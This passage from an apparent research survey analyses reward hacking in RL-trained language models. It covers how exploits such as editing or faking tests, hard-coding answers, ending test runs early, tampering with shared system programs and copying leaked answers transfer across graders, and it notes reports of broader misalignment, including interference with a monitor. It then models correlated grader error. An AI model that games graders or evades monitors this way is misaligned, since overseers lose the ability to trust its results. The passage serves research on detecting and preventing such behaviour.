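Developers have begun to separate grading from the agent. In May 2026, Harbor (2026) added an option to grade in a second sandbox that receives only the files a task names. This one change to shared code can protect many environments, but each task has to opt in. Prime Intellect's documentation for a training library that runs Harbor tasks lists separate grading as a feature still missing.

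The training system in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) grades each patch in a separate environment during reinforcement learning. It also gives zero reward to passing submissions that a judge model identifies as successful exploits. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), an agent searched the training environments for exploits and found many that had never appeared in training. The developers repeated the search and repairs until the agent found none, but the model they were about to train could still find others if it searched better than the agent.

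### Hardening without further training

BenchJack deliberately searched for exploits, whereas the 13 commercial and open models in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* were only given tasks to complete, such as cleaning data or speeding up a program. The drop in exploits after hardening came from four measures combined, each of which had a much weaker effect alone.

| Measure | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
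| None | 6.5% |
| Randomized intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Restricted file access | 4.1% |
| Grading outside the sandbox, with strict parsing and protected files | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The paper does not break down the remaining exploits by category, so it can't show directly whether models switched from one kind to another. But under full hardening, only 0.8% of runs contained any detected exploit, so such switches must have been rare. The results for restricted file access also show little sign of switching. Use of leaked answers or metadata made up 24% of all exploits, and the restriction reduced exploits by 37%. If models that lost access to this information had often switched to another exploit, the drop would probably have been smaller than 24%. In one example, OpenAI's o3 copied answers from a metadata file but solved the task honestly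 when the file was absent.

However, fixed rules classified the runs, so a shift to an unfamiliar exploit could have gone undetected. A manual check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits, but the 95% upper limit on the share of unflagged runs containing one is about 6%, far above the 0.8% that the rules detected after hardening. The hardened tasks also remained solvable, so models that lost an exploit usually had an honest alternative. On more difficult versions of the tasks, with the same exploits available, all 13 models cheated more, with o3's rate rising from 11.8% to 19.6%. Models might therefore look for substitute exploits more often when a task is difficult to solve honestly.

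*ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses tests that contradict the instructions, so models can pass only by cheating. Making the test files read-only stopped models from editing them and was particularly effective for Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated that way. Models still cheated in other ways, including special-casing the tests. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero but also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks.

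None of these models was trained further after the change, so they weren't rewarded for trying something new. Repairing the harness during training is a harder test.

### Changing the grader during training

Beigi and colleagues repaired a test harness midway through reinforcement learning. Their 14-billion-parameter coding model trained against a harness with incomplete tests and three known flaws. One flaw let the model make wrong answers compare as equal to right ones, another let it end the test program early, and the third let it change the test framework's configuration. They counted an output as an exploit if it scored at least 0.8 with the flawed harness and below 0.1 with the complete tests.

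At about step 180, when 40% of outputs were exploits, training split into several branches, each starting from a copy of the model and using a different reward. The model received no information about the change.

| Reward after step 180 | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| Only the false comparison still works | 61% for this exploit after 60 steps |
| Only the configuration change still works | 54% for this exploit after 60 steps |
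| Only the early exit still works | 49% for this exploit after 60 steps |
| Gold check | 6% within 20 steps, later 3% |
| Random reward | 4% to 7% |
| Gold check for 80 steps, then the original flawed harness | Back to a sustained 25% after 22 more steps |

In each of the first three branches, the exploit that still worked accounted for 85% to 91% of all exploits. If each output used only one exploit, the three together made up at most 40% of outputs at step 180, or about 13% each on average. After 60 steps in the branches where each still worked, they averaged 55% of outputs. Repairing two of the three flaws therefore left the model cheating about as often as before, or more, and mostly through the remaining flaw.

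Beigi and colleagues interpret this as evidence of an adaptive ability rather than a memorized trick. They also showed the model a fixed set of exploits and asked whether each solution was correct, whether a limited grader would accept it, and why. At step 180, the model answered all three questions well for 74% of the examples. The figure was still 73% at the end of a branch with all three flaws blocked and 71% after late training on the gold check. Only random reward brought it down towards the 15% typical of an honest model. In the first three branches, the model's ability to explain the surviving exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of that exploit did.

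The questions show that the model could still recognize exploits after it had mostly stopped using them. But the examples were fixed, so they don't show that it would recognize a flaw in a new harness. The first three branches also didn't require it to discover new exploits. The model was already cheating in 40% of its outputs when the grader changed, and continued reward could have strengthened whichever familiar exploit still worked.

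Models can also change the form of an exploit during training even if the grader stays the same. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, two small models began rewriting the tests within the first ten steps, but their own programs usually failed the rewritten tests. The models switched to legitimate solutions, then after about step 25 went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that any program would pass. A low exploit rate soon after a repair may therefore be temporary.

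Models also find new exploits after repairs to very different graders. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to find profitable strategies in simulated regulations and added a rule to its prompt after each loophole it exploited. The model kept finding subtler loopholes. The reward explicitly favored new high scores among strategies that obeyed the added rules, so it encouraged the search more than an ordinary repair would. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) added about 15,000 examples aimed at known exploits to a reward model's training data. A model trained against the new version still learned to exploit it, and its scores on a separate benchmark rose and then fell.

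### Relearning or immediate transfer

The last branch returned to cheating in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Because it was trained in the original harness on the same problems, this was fast relearning rather than transfer to a new environment.

The model may relearn quickly partly because 3% of its outputs still cheated after training on the gold check. If the algorithm compares groups of 16 answers, about 39% of groups would contain at least one exploit for the restored harness to reward (1 − 0.97^16). At a starting rate of 0.1%, only about 1.6% of groups would. A model that kept a few exploits could therefore relearn much faster than a new model, even if it had no general skill at finding flaws.

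Separating relearning from transfer would take one more experiment, with two copies of the same model. The first trains on the flawed harness until it cheats regularly, and the second trains on the gold check for the same number of steps. Both then attempt new tasks in a separately written harness with a flaw that neither has seen. The models must be able to inspect this harness, unlike the hidden one in the original experiment.

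The researchers would first switch off training and count how often each model attempts the new exploit. If the exploit-trained model attempts it more often than the control, the tendency has transferred immediately. They would then train both models against the new harness and record how long each takes to reach a sustained exploit rate of 25%. This result is easiest to interpret if the models start with similar attempt rates, because more frequent attempts at the start would speed up learning on their own. If the exploit-trained model still learns faster from an equal start, its earlier training has made new exploits easier for it to learn. If it neither attempts the exploit more often nor learns it faster, the 22-step return was probably specific to the original harness.

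A third test would run the original tasks in the new harness to show whether familiar problems alone bring the cheating back. All three tests could use the same two trained models, so the main extra work would be building a second harness with a flaw about as easy to find as those in the first.

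## Transfer to environments with unrelated graders

In the crossed design, the condition with new tasks and an independent grader gives the best evidence that a model carries a habit of exploiting graders from one environment to another, but no published experiment has tested this condition cleanly. The source and target environments always share something, usually the subject, the prompt style or the judge that counts the exploits, and the strength of the evidence depends on what they share.

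Researchers disagree about what a model carries over to an environment with an unrelated grader. It may carry over specific techniques, such as editing a test file, which it applies wherever they fit. Or it may carry over a general tendency to pursue reward by whatever means an environment offers, including means it has never used. Specific techniques should help only against graders with familiar kinds of flaw, while a general tendency should increase cheating almost anywhere there is a score to gain.

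### Early experiments

In 2024, researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on four sets of multiple-choice questions in which the top-scoring answer was an exploit rather than the honest or helpful answer, for example because it agreed with an opinion the user had stated. In each of 15 rounds, the model answered every question five times, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the answers that scored highest. After this training, the model chose the exploit on four other sets of questions 2.6 times as often on average as before. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point on questions about an email assistant to 19 on questions about selecting code.

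The same team built all eight sets, every question was multiple choice, and the model always reasoned in the same kind of hidden scratchpad. Picking an option also takes little skill, so the experiment could detect a change in the model's willingness to cheat but not in its ability to find a flaw. The untrained model is a weak comparison, because a companion experiment found that fine-tuning on honest, helpful answers also raised the exploit rate in most settings. Fine-tuning on exploits raised it further, to between 1.3 and 2 times the level of the best baseline.

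In 2025, Taylor, Chua and colleagues moved to free text in *School of Reward Hacks*, fine-tuning four models on 1,073 short dialogues covering 35 kinds of harmless task. In each dialogue, the user sets a task and explains how they will score the answer, and the assistant writes a poor answer that scores well. The trained models beat both baselines on five of seven evaluations, which included choosing a grader and rewriting a reward function. Like the training dialogues, these evaluations drew the model's attention to how it would be scored.

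A chess test had much less in common with the training data. The model played through a command line, and to cheat, it had to study the program that ran the game and then fake a win in several steps. The trained model tried to cheat in 94% of games, even when nobody asked it to. But when the researchers asked it to cheat, it succeeded only 8% of the time, down from 27% before training. Models trained on honest dialogues had a similar problem, so the short training examples had probably weakened the skills needed for a long task.

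These models learned from demonstrations, so no flawed grader had rewarded them for finding an exploit. The experiment shows how far exploiting behavior learned by imitation can transfer, which may differ from how far the same behavior transfers when it is learned through reward.

### How much depends on a familiar prompt

Khalifa and colleagues rewarded the exploit when they trained models on arithmetic puzzles with an editable test file. They then tested the models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 41% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. In Qwen3-8B, the share was still 3% after the demonstrations and reached 17% only after reinforcement learning.

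Penalizing the exploit in the source environment, a set of arithmetic puzzles, also reduced cheating in the target environments. As the researchers increased the penalty, Qwen2.5-7B's cheating rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on the harder LeetCode problems. This is good evidence that rewarding the exploit on the puzzles caused much of the cheating on the coding problems.

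The tests were new, and gpt-5-nano, the judge that counted the cheats, had played no part in the reward. However, the HumanEval prompt closely copied the puzzle prompt. It contained a solution file and a test file, instructions to return edited versions of both, and a statement that reward depended on passing. A model that had learned to respond to this setup would have recognized it.

Khalifa and colleagues argue for a disposition to cheat because the exploit changed from overriding the checker in the puzzles to copying visible test values on HumanEval. The judge's instructions weaken that argument, because both criteria for cheating described hard-coded values and neither told the judge to flag overwritten tests.

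Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of exploit in a close replication, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They gave Qwen3-8B the same demonstrations, trained it on the same puzzles in several ways, and tested it on HumanEval and LeetCode with a very similar two-file prompt. In the table, "fake tests" are replacement tests that always pass, and the rows for trained models are averages over three runs.

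| Training | HumanEval: fake tests | HumanEval: hard-coded answers | LeetCode: fake tests | LeetCode: hard-coded answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Puzzles, flawed grader | 26.3% | 2.7% | 19.2% | 31.2% |
| Puzzles, with a penalty for fake tests | 0.5% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 28.8% |
| LeetCode problems, no exploit available | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 7.2% |

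On HumanEval, the main exploit was the one the flawed grader had rewarded most. When training penalized fake tests, they disappeared from both benchmarks, even though the model kept cheating on the puzzles in another way. So far, training seems to add individual exploits to the model's repertoire or keep them out.

Hard-coding on LeetCode is harder to explain that way. It more than tripled under both kinds of puzzle training, although the puzzles offer no opportunity for it. Each puzzle is a single case with no held-back tests. The penalized group's figure is uncertain, with a standard error of about 10 points, but the other group's is much more precise. The models had evidently learned something broader than how to rewrite tests.

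The last row is a partial control for the general effects of reinforcement learning. Training with no exploit available did not increase cheating, but it made the models much better at LeetCode, so they had less need to cheat there. Training on the arithmetic puzzles with no exploit available would have been a closer control.

Ward and colleagues also changed the prompt, and the transfer mostly disappeared. They tested a model trained with their own method, which directs learned cheating into a removable set of parameters, and left those parameters in place. With the two-file prompt, this model cheated in 39.6% of its LeetCode outputs, up from 11.5% before reinforcement learning. When it could see the tests but not edit them, it still hard-coded answers in 40.6% of outputs, up from 12.3%. In four other variants that looked less like the training prompt, its cheating rate stayed within about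 2 points of the starting model's.

Some of the variants may have removed an opportunity to cheat as well as a cue, since a model can't copy test values it can't see. Even so, the result suggests that much of the transfer from the puzzles depended on a familiar layout. Khalifa and colleagues' rates might also be much lower with a different prompt.

### Unfamiliar exploits and unfamiliar subjects

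EleutherAI's test set separates exploit types more strictly, because each type has its own flawed grader and the fine-tuning data included none of the tested types. GPT-OSS 20B used roughly 70% as many of these new exploits without being asked as it could find on request. For Qwen 3 32B, the ratio was below 15%.

Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request, though they found some exploits only after fine-tuning. So GPT-OSS largely became more willing to use exploits, which favors the explanation that a disposition transferred.

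The environments were still closely related. All the problems came from one library of coding tasks, and each description contained hints, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, from which a model could in principle work out the flaw. A model could therefore have learned to look for suspicious details in this library's descriptions. Running the same models on another team's exploitable tasks, without hints, would show whether the habit extends further.

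*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* reports transfer across the widest change of subject. Training on code gaming increased sycophancy, and training on sycophancy increased code gaming. No test file or coding technique could have caused the rise in sycophancy. The paper also reports how well detectors trained on the reward model's internal representations in one domain worked in the others. Accuracy is the chance that a detector ranks a random exploit as more suspicious than a random genuine answer, so guessing gives 0.5. Detectors for sycophancy and excessive length worked fairly well on each other's exploits (0.75 to 0.77), but transfer to or from code gaming was barely better than guessing (0.55 to 0.62). Exploiting therefore spread between coding and conversation even though the reward model represented the two kinds of exploit quite differently.

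Ordinary reinforcement learning against a reward model could explain part of the spread more simply, because it can raise sycophancy by itself. In the same paper, it raised sycophancy in Llama-2-7B from 36.2% to 71.8%. The paper doesn't make clear whether one reward model scored both coding answers and conversation. If so, its higher scores for agreeable answers could have influenced the coding run directly. A comparison model trained to solve the coding tasks honestly would have helped rule this out. The training also gave the model extra reward for evading the detector, which is unusual and may have encouraged a broader search for exploits than a normal grader would.

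Comparing released models is another way to avoid shared graders. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero on identical tasks. The two come from the same base model but differ in later training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, gives exploit rates of 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. DeepSeek released both models more than a year before the benchmark appeared, so neither could have trained on its graders. Reinforcement learning made up much more of R1-Zero's post-training, but the models also differed in other ways. It is also unknown whether R1-Zero learned to cheat during training. The survey calls the comparison suggestive and warns against pooling different exploit mechanisms into one rate.

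### Reinforcement learning on many exploitable environments

The best evidence for a toolkit comes from a 2026 experiment with Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b. Researchers trained both models by reinforcement learning alone on a large, varied set of exploitable coding environments. They did not tell the models, through documents, demonstrations or prompts, that the graders had flaws. Some environments came from existing software-engineering benchmarks, and the researchers built others to require a range of exploits, so that a model could not succeed everywhere with one memorized exploit.

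In one environment, GPT-OSS faced many varied tests that it could not overwrite or special-case. The researchers expected it to need real reasoning to evade them. Instead, it learned to tamper with a system program that all the tests depended on, which defeated the whole harness at once despite the tests' variety.

Both trained models attempted exploits much more often than the untrained ones in several environments outside the training set, including ImpossibleBench, the tasks from *School of Reward Hacks* and a chess game. They also succeeded more often. In another new environment, the researchers expected the model to cheat by acquiring more processors than allowed for a timed calculation. Cheating there rose steadily over training, but the model mostly cheated by doing part of the work before the timer started instead.

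Reuse of a familiar harness can't explain these results, but most of the environments involved software engineering, and the models cheated much more often on such tasks than on others. However, their cheating also increased on the non-coding tasks in *School of Reward Hacks*.

Transfer was nevertheless inconsistent. The researchers expected the models to succeed every time in some environments that resembled the training ones, but the models fell well short. In a maze task, the model could have found the file containing the reward function and exploited it. It seldom looked, but when it did, it exploited the flaw. The models often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped, or misjudged what the grader would reward.

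The researchers concluded that the models had learned a varied set of exploits and a slight preference for using them over honest work. They argued that a model with a general drive for reward would have improved fairly evenly wherever it could game a score. This assumes that such a model would also have the ability and the tendency to search for exploits. A model might have this drive but explore poorly, and a small length penalty during training may have discouraged exploration further. The researchers acknowledged these possibilities, and added that Kimi was difficult to train and that more seeds or longer training might have produced a more consistent drive.

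### When the model knows what is rewarded

Højmark and colleagues avoid the problem of searching by teaching the model what its grader prefers. Besides the honesty test described earlier, they used documents about a harmless preference, such as for one of two equivalent ways to build a list in Python. Describing only the grader's preference would make the results ambiguous, because the model may infer that users share it and adopt the style to please them. The documents therefore give the grader and another party, such as users, opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B, and a second copy learns the reverse.

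grader gap = rate of A when the grader prefers A − rate of A when the grader prefers B

If the first copy writes style A in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favor. The gap is negative if the model follows users instead.

The researchers tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained by reinforcement learning to cheat on coding tasks. These were also based on gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, and may be the same models used in the experiment above. Against users, the gap rose from 29 to 83 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 0 to 7 in Kimi. Averaged over three opponents (users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law), the gap more than doubled in gpt-oss-120b, as reported earlier, and rose from 2 to 15 points in Kimi.

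The style test has no flaw to exploit, and the documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so a collection of cheating techniques can't explain the increase. Højmark and colleagues infer that the models had acquired a broad tendency to satisfy the grader. The source and target still shared a subject, since Redwood's models had learned to cheat in programming tasks and the target also involved programming.

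The same tendency grew in OpenAI's o3 during a training run meant to improve capabilities, not to teach cheating. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor increased from early to late checkpoints, while gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on some others. In a second test of honesty, the model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed. The late checkpoint's behavior again depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, while the early checkpoint's behavior depended on this much less.

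These measurements have a few weaknesses. The evidence on o3 comes from a single run. Kimi's increase was small, and on one of the four coding evaluations its gaps were smaller or negative. Models sometimes failed to recall the invented facts during a task, so a small gap may mean that the documents didn't work rather than that the model ignores its grader.

Reward-seeking and cheating are also distinct. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can cheat from a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without taking the grader into account. A reward-seeking model, meanwhile, may behave well as long as the grader rewards good behavior.

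Together, the two experiments suggest something between a toolkit and a general drive. The trained models, GPT-OSS in particular, readily pursue a reward when their context describes or hints at it, but they seldom search for that information. That would explain why the model in the maze rarely looked for the reward function file but exploited the function whenever it found the file. It also fits EleutherAI's results, since the task descriptions there contained hints. Taylor and colleagues' chess result fits less well, because cheating at chess took some investigation and the model attempted it in nearly every game.

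### Misbehavior beyond cheating

Learning to cheat might also change a model's behavior where it has no score to gain. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Golechha and colleagues summarize the result as models becoming more broadly misaligned after learning to cheat in Anthropic's production training environments. Khalifa and colleagues list the effects as pretending to be aligned, cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging safety-related code. We would not expect any of these effects if the models had learned only a set of coding exploits.

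The 2026 experiment with Kimi and GPT-OSS found almost nothing like this. Before and after training, both models scored near zero on six of the Anthropic evaluations, except that Kimi sometimes interfered with a monitor. The researchers also tried to provoke wider misbehavior by telling the models during training that cheating was a sign of a broken, unsafe model, while still rewarding them for cheating. Cheating fell briefly and then recovered, and the models were no more misaligned than before.

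Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with open models. Their models cheated consistently, but wider misbehavior appeared in only some models and runs.

Documents about exploits are one possible reason for the disagreement. Both Anthropic and Golechha and colleagues used such documents before reinforcement learning, which may have taught the models to treat many separate tricks as a single kind of wrongdoing. But both groups also saw some wider misbehavior when they described the exploits in the prompt instead, so the documents can't be essential. Kimi and GPT-OSS are not immune to misalignment either, since fine-tuning them on examples of insecure code produced it.

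The range of training tasks may also matter. Taylor and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 became misaligned after learning exploits across many kinds of task, including poetry, but not after learning only coding exploits. This agrees with the null result for Kimi and GPT-OSS, which were trained almost entirely on software engineering, but not with Anthropic's result, which also came from reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The studies differed in their models, training methods and the realism of their environments, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

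Cheating can spread to new environments without wider misbehavior. Kimi and GPT-OSS also cheated in new environments but still passed the misalignment tests. A developer therefore can't treat passing such tests as evidence that an exploit has stayed in the environment where the model learned it.

### What each reading predicts for the crossed design

All three readings predict extra cheating when an independent grader has a familiar kind of flaw. Telling them apart requires independent graders with unfamiliar flaws, some obvious and others that take effort to find. The table gives the predicted attempt rate on new tasks, relative to that of a model trained honestly for the same number of steps.

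| Flaw in the independent grader | Toolkit | Willing to cheat but not to search | General drive for reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Unfamiliar kind, in plain view | About the same | Higher | Higher |
| Unfamiliar kind, hard to find | About the same | About the same | Higher |

Switching graders during training has not answered the question, because in the main experiment the model had already used every exploit that remained after the repair and never reached the second or third row.

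The spread between graders also helps distinguish a toolkit from a general drive. In the earlier example, the trained model cheated 12 points more often than the untrained one when both the tasks and the grader were new. Suppose this is an average over four independent graders. With a toolkit, the increase might be 48 points for the one grader with a familiar flaw and zero for the other three. With a general drive, it might be close to 12 points for each. Both cases give the same average, so a study needs to report each grader's result separately.

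Differences in difficulty could produce a similar spread. To check, the experimenter can ask the same model to look for an exploit in each environment, as EleutherAI did, and compare how often it finds one with how often it cheats in ordinary runs. A model that finds the flaw in 40% of attempts on request but uses it in only 2% of ordinary runs lacks the inclination to cheat. If it finds the flaw in only 2% of attempts even on request, a low attempt rate in ordinary runs is weak evidence about its inclination. Recording how often the model inspects the grader's files would help distinguish a model that doesn't search from one that searches and fails.

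Ward and colleagues' results are also a reason to run every cell with two prompts, one that resembles the source prompt and one that doesn't. If the model cheats less under the unfamiliar prompt even with the original tasks and grader, the cheating depends on a cue in the prompt. Researchers who used only the familiar prompt would mistake this for a general disposition to cheat.

Relearning speed should follow the same pattern as attempts. A model with a toolkit of exploits should return to cheating quickly when the new grader has a familiar flaw, but learn an unfamiliar exploit no faster than the honestly trained control. A model with a general drive to cheat should learn both familiar and unfamiliar exploits faster than the control.

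Højmark and colleagues' style test could also be run on the same trained models. It doesn't require an exploitable flaw, so differences in the ability to find exploits can't affect the result. If the models learned only a toolkit, their grader gap should be no larger than that of the honestly trained control. Under both other readings, it should be larger. The control is especially important here because o3's gap grew during ordinary training.

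## Estimating how much grader error is shared

The crossed design relies on an independent grader, but a grader may be only partly independent. To estimate how much error two graders share, researchers can give them the same wrong outputs and count how many both mark as correct.

Suppose each of two graders accepts 10% of the wrong outputs, and 6% pass both. The second grader then accepts 60% of the wrong outputs that the first accepts. If their errors were independent, it would accept only 10% of them, and 1% of the wrong outputs (0.1 × 0.1) would pass both. The conditional error rate, 60% here, is the most useful figure for exploit transfer because it estimates how often an output that earns undeserved reward from one grader would also earn it from the other.

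The correlation between the graders' errors puts the same information on a standard scale. With error rates p₁ and p₂,

r = (joint rate − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

which gives (0.06 − 0.01) / 0.09 ≈ 0.56.

The two measures can diverge when one grader is stricter. Suppose the first grader accepts 10% of wrong outputs and the second accepts 5%, all of which the first also accepts. An exploit of the second grader then always works on the first, but an exploit of the first works on the second only half the time. The correlation is 0.69 in both directions, the highest value these error rates allow. A study should therefore publish both error rates and the joint rate.

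Rearranging the formula shows why a less related grader may not help:

joint rate = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If a developer replaces the second grader with one that has a correlation of only 0.35 with the first but accepts 20% of wrong outputs, the joint rate becomes 6.2%, slightly worse than before. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a similar trade-off among 15 open-weight models that judged whether claims were true. They read each model's judgment from its internal activations with a simple classifier. Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the correlation also fell, but the joint rate rose slightly.

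### The common-cause fraction

Engineers who design backup systems have long had to estimate how often parts fail together from one cause. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with much of the early work on these common-cause failures. The simplest model divides a component's failures into those from a cause that disables every component at once and those that occur independently. The common-cause fraction, β, is the share of the component's failures that are of the first kind.

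In the example with two graders, let c be the share of wrong outputs that fool both through a common cause. The model then gives

joint rate = c + (0.10 − c)² / (1 − c) = 0.06

so c is about 5.8% and β about 58%. A third grader of the same kind would barely help. All three would accept 5.8% of wrong outputs, compared with 6.0% for two graders and 0.1% for three independent ones.

This model assumes that a common cause fools every grader, which data on pairs of graders can't confirm. If three graders each accept 10% of wrong outputs and every pair jointly accepts 6%, all three could jointly accept anywhere from 2% to 6%, so researchers need to count these outputs directly.

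#### Twenty-seven programs and one specification

Separately written programs can also fail on the same inputs, even when they share no code. In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests.

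The researchers then ran one million more tests and compared the programs' outputs with those of a gold program that had already gone through several million. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and all of them gave correct results on more than 99% of tests. But several programs failed on the same test far more often than independence would predict, and on some tests eight failed together. If failures had been independent, a million tests would have produced such a coincidence less than once in ten billion experiments, even with each program failing as often as its published reliability range allows.

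Knight and Leveson suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on the difficult parts of a problem. When they asked the programmers which parts were hardest, the answers were very similar. Supporters of the method later argued that better development practices could restore independence. For graders, the result means that two teams can write separate harnesses for the same task and still overlook the same cases.

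Some developers at the time proposed running two versions of a program on large numbers of test cases and treating agreement as proof of correctness. This method can't detect an error that both versions make. Using agreement between two judges to validate a grader has the same weakness.

*Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) says that language models have revived interest in the method by making extra versions cheap to produce. A developer could now generate five harnesses in an afternoon, but if one model wrote them all, we would have even less reason to expect independent errors than we had with the 27 students.

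Independence is also very hard to demonstrate when errors are rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software with extremely low failure rates. Suppose two graders each accept one exploit in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will accept the same exploit about once in a million attempts. Showing with 95% confidence that the joint rate is no higher than that would take about three million attempts with no joint acceptances.

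### The effective number of graders

For more than two graders, the average correlation between pairs gives an effective number:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This formula applies the design effect for clustered outputs to graders, where k is the number of graders and r is their mean pairwise correlation. The graders count as k independent graders if r is 0, and as one if r is 1.

The formula also works for a training mix. Researchers record whether the grading in each environment accepts each class of exploit. The correlation between two environments' records then measures how much they tend to accept the same classes.

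Suppose 60 environments use four graders, 15 environments each. The correlation is 0.5 between environments with the same grader and 0.1 between environments with different graders. Each environment has 14 others that use its grader and 45 that don't, so

r = (14 × 0.5 + 45 × 0.1) / 59 ≈ 0.195

n = 60 / (1 + 59 × 0.195) ≈ 4.8

If every environment had its own grader and the correlation between them were still 0.1, the effective number n would be about 8.7, so using only four graders nearly halves it. Even with separate graders, n could not exceed 10 (1/0.1), no matter how many environments the developer added.

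The effective number describes how much an average over all the environments varies. The conditional error rate is still the right measure of the chance that an exploit will work in two particular environments.

### Splitting the error variance

The same correlations show where the variation comes from. The table divides a total variance of 100 into four parts, using invented values.

| Part | What it represents | Variance | Data needed to estimate it |
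|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Exploits that fool graders in general | 10 | Environments with different graders, compared with a gold check |
| Grader-specific | Exploits that fool one grader wherever it is used | 40 | Several environments for each grader |
| Environment-specific | Tasks on which an exploit is easy to miss, whichever grader scores them | 30 | Outputs from one environment, divided between two graders |
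| Residual | Differences between single outputs and random variation in scoring | 20 | Fresh outputs in the same environment with the same grader |

The first two values follow from the correlations in the example. Environments with different graders have only the shared part in common, so their correlation is 0.1. Environments with the same grader also have the grader-specific part in common, which raises the correlation to 0.5.

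Separating the other two parts takes more data. If different graders score different outputs from one environment and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, subtracting the shared 0.1 leaves 0.3 for the environment. Errors on fresh outputs from that environment, scored by the same grader, should then have a correlation of 0.8 (0.1 shared, 0.4 from the grader and 0.3 from the environment). A measured value of 0.9 would suggest that this grader has an extra weakness in this environment.

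In most training mixes, the grader and the tasks change together, so the data don't separate their effects. Rescoring saved outputs with a second grader does this without further training.

The split also shows that adding graders would stabilize the average more than adding environments. The variance of the average is 10 + 40/4 + 50/60 ≈ 20.8, which again gives an effective number of 4.8 (100/20.8). Nearly half of that variance comes from the shared part, nearly half from having only four graders, and about 4% from the limited number of environments. Doubling the environments to 120 would raise the effective number only to 4.9, while doubling the graders to eight would raise it to 6.3.

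#### Why the shared part needs a gold check

The graders' scores can't reveal an error that all of them make. Suppose every grader gives an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and every grader may have overrated it by 3 points. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this in general. Disagreement between graders measures only the errors they don't share, so low disagreement doesn't show that the graders are accurate.

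Some methods try to replace a gold check with an assumption about quality. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the strongest pattern common to the judges' scores is the true quality of the answers and that weaker patterns are biases, such as a preference for length. The method reduced error by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks. The assumption is riskier after training, when the strongest common pattern could be an exploit that all the judges score highly. For cases where the assumption may fail, the paper suggests a small set of human ratings.

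Pairs of contradictory claims can give a lower bound on shared error without a gold check. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, even if nobody knows which one it is. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models jointly accepted were false, and the contradictions alone gave lower bounds of 2% to 11%. The method misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so a low result is not evidence of independence.

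### Nine judges and two effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the effective number for a panel of nine language models from seven companies. In the main experiment, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. The judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs.

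The mean correlation between the nine judges' errors was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). Allowing for unequal correlations gave 2.16. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

To find out how much this reduced accuracy, Kohli simulated judges that kept their individual error patterns but voted independently. The table compares the simulated panels with the real ones on the main task (MNLI) and three others. In RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two responses.

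| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Panel accuracy if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

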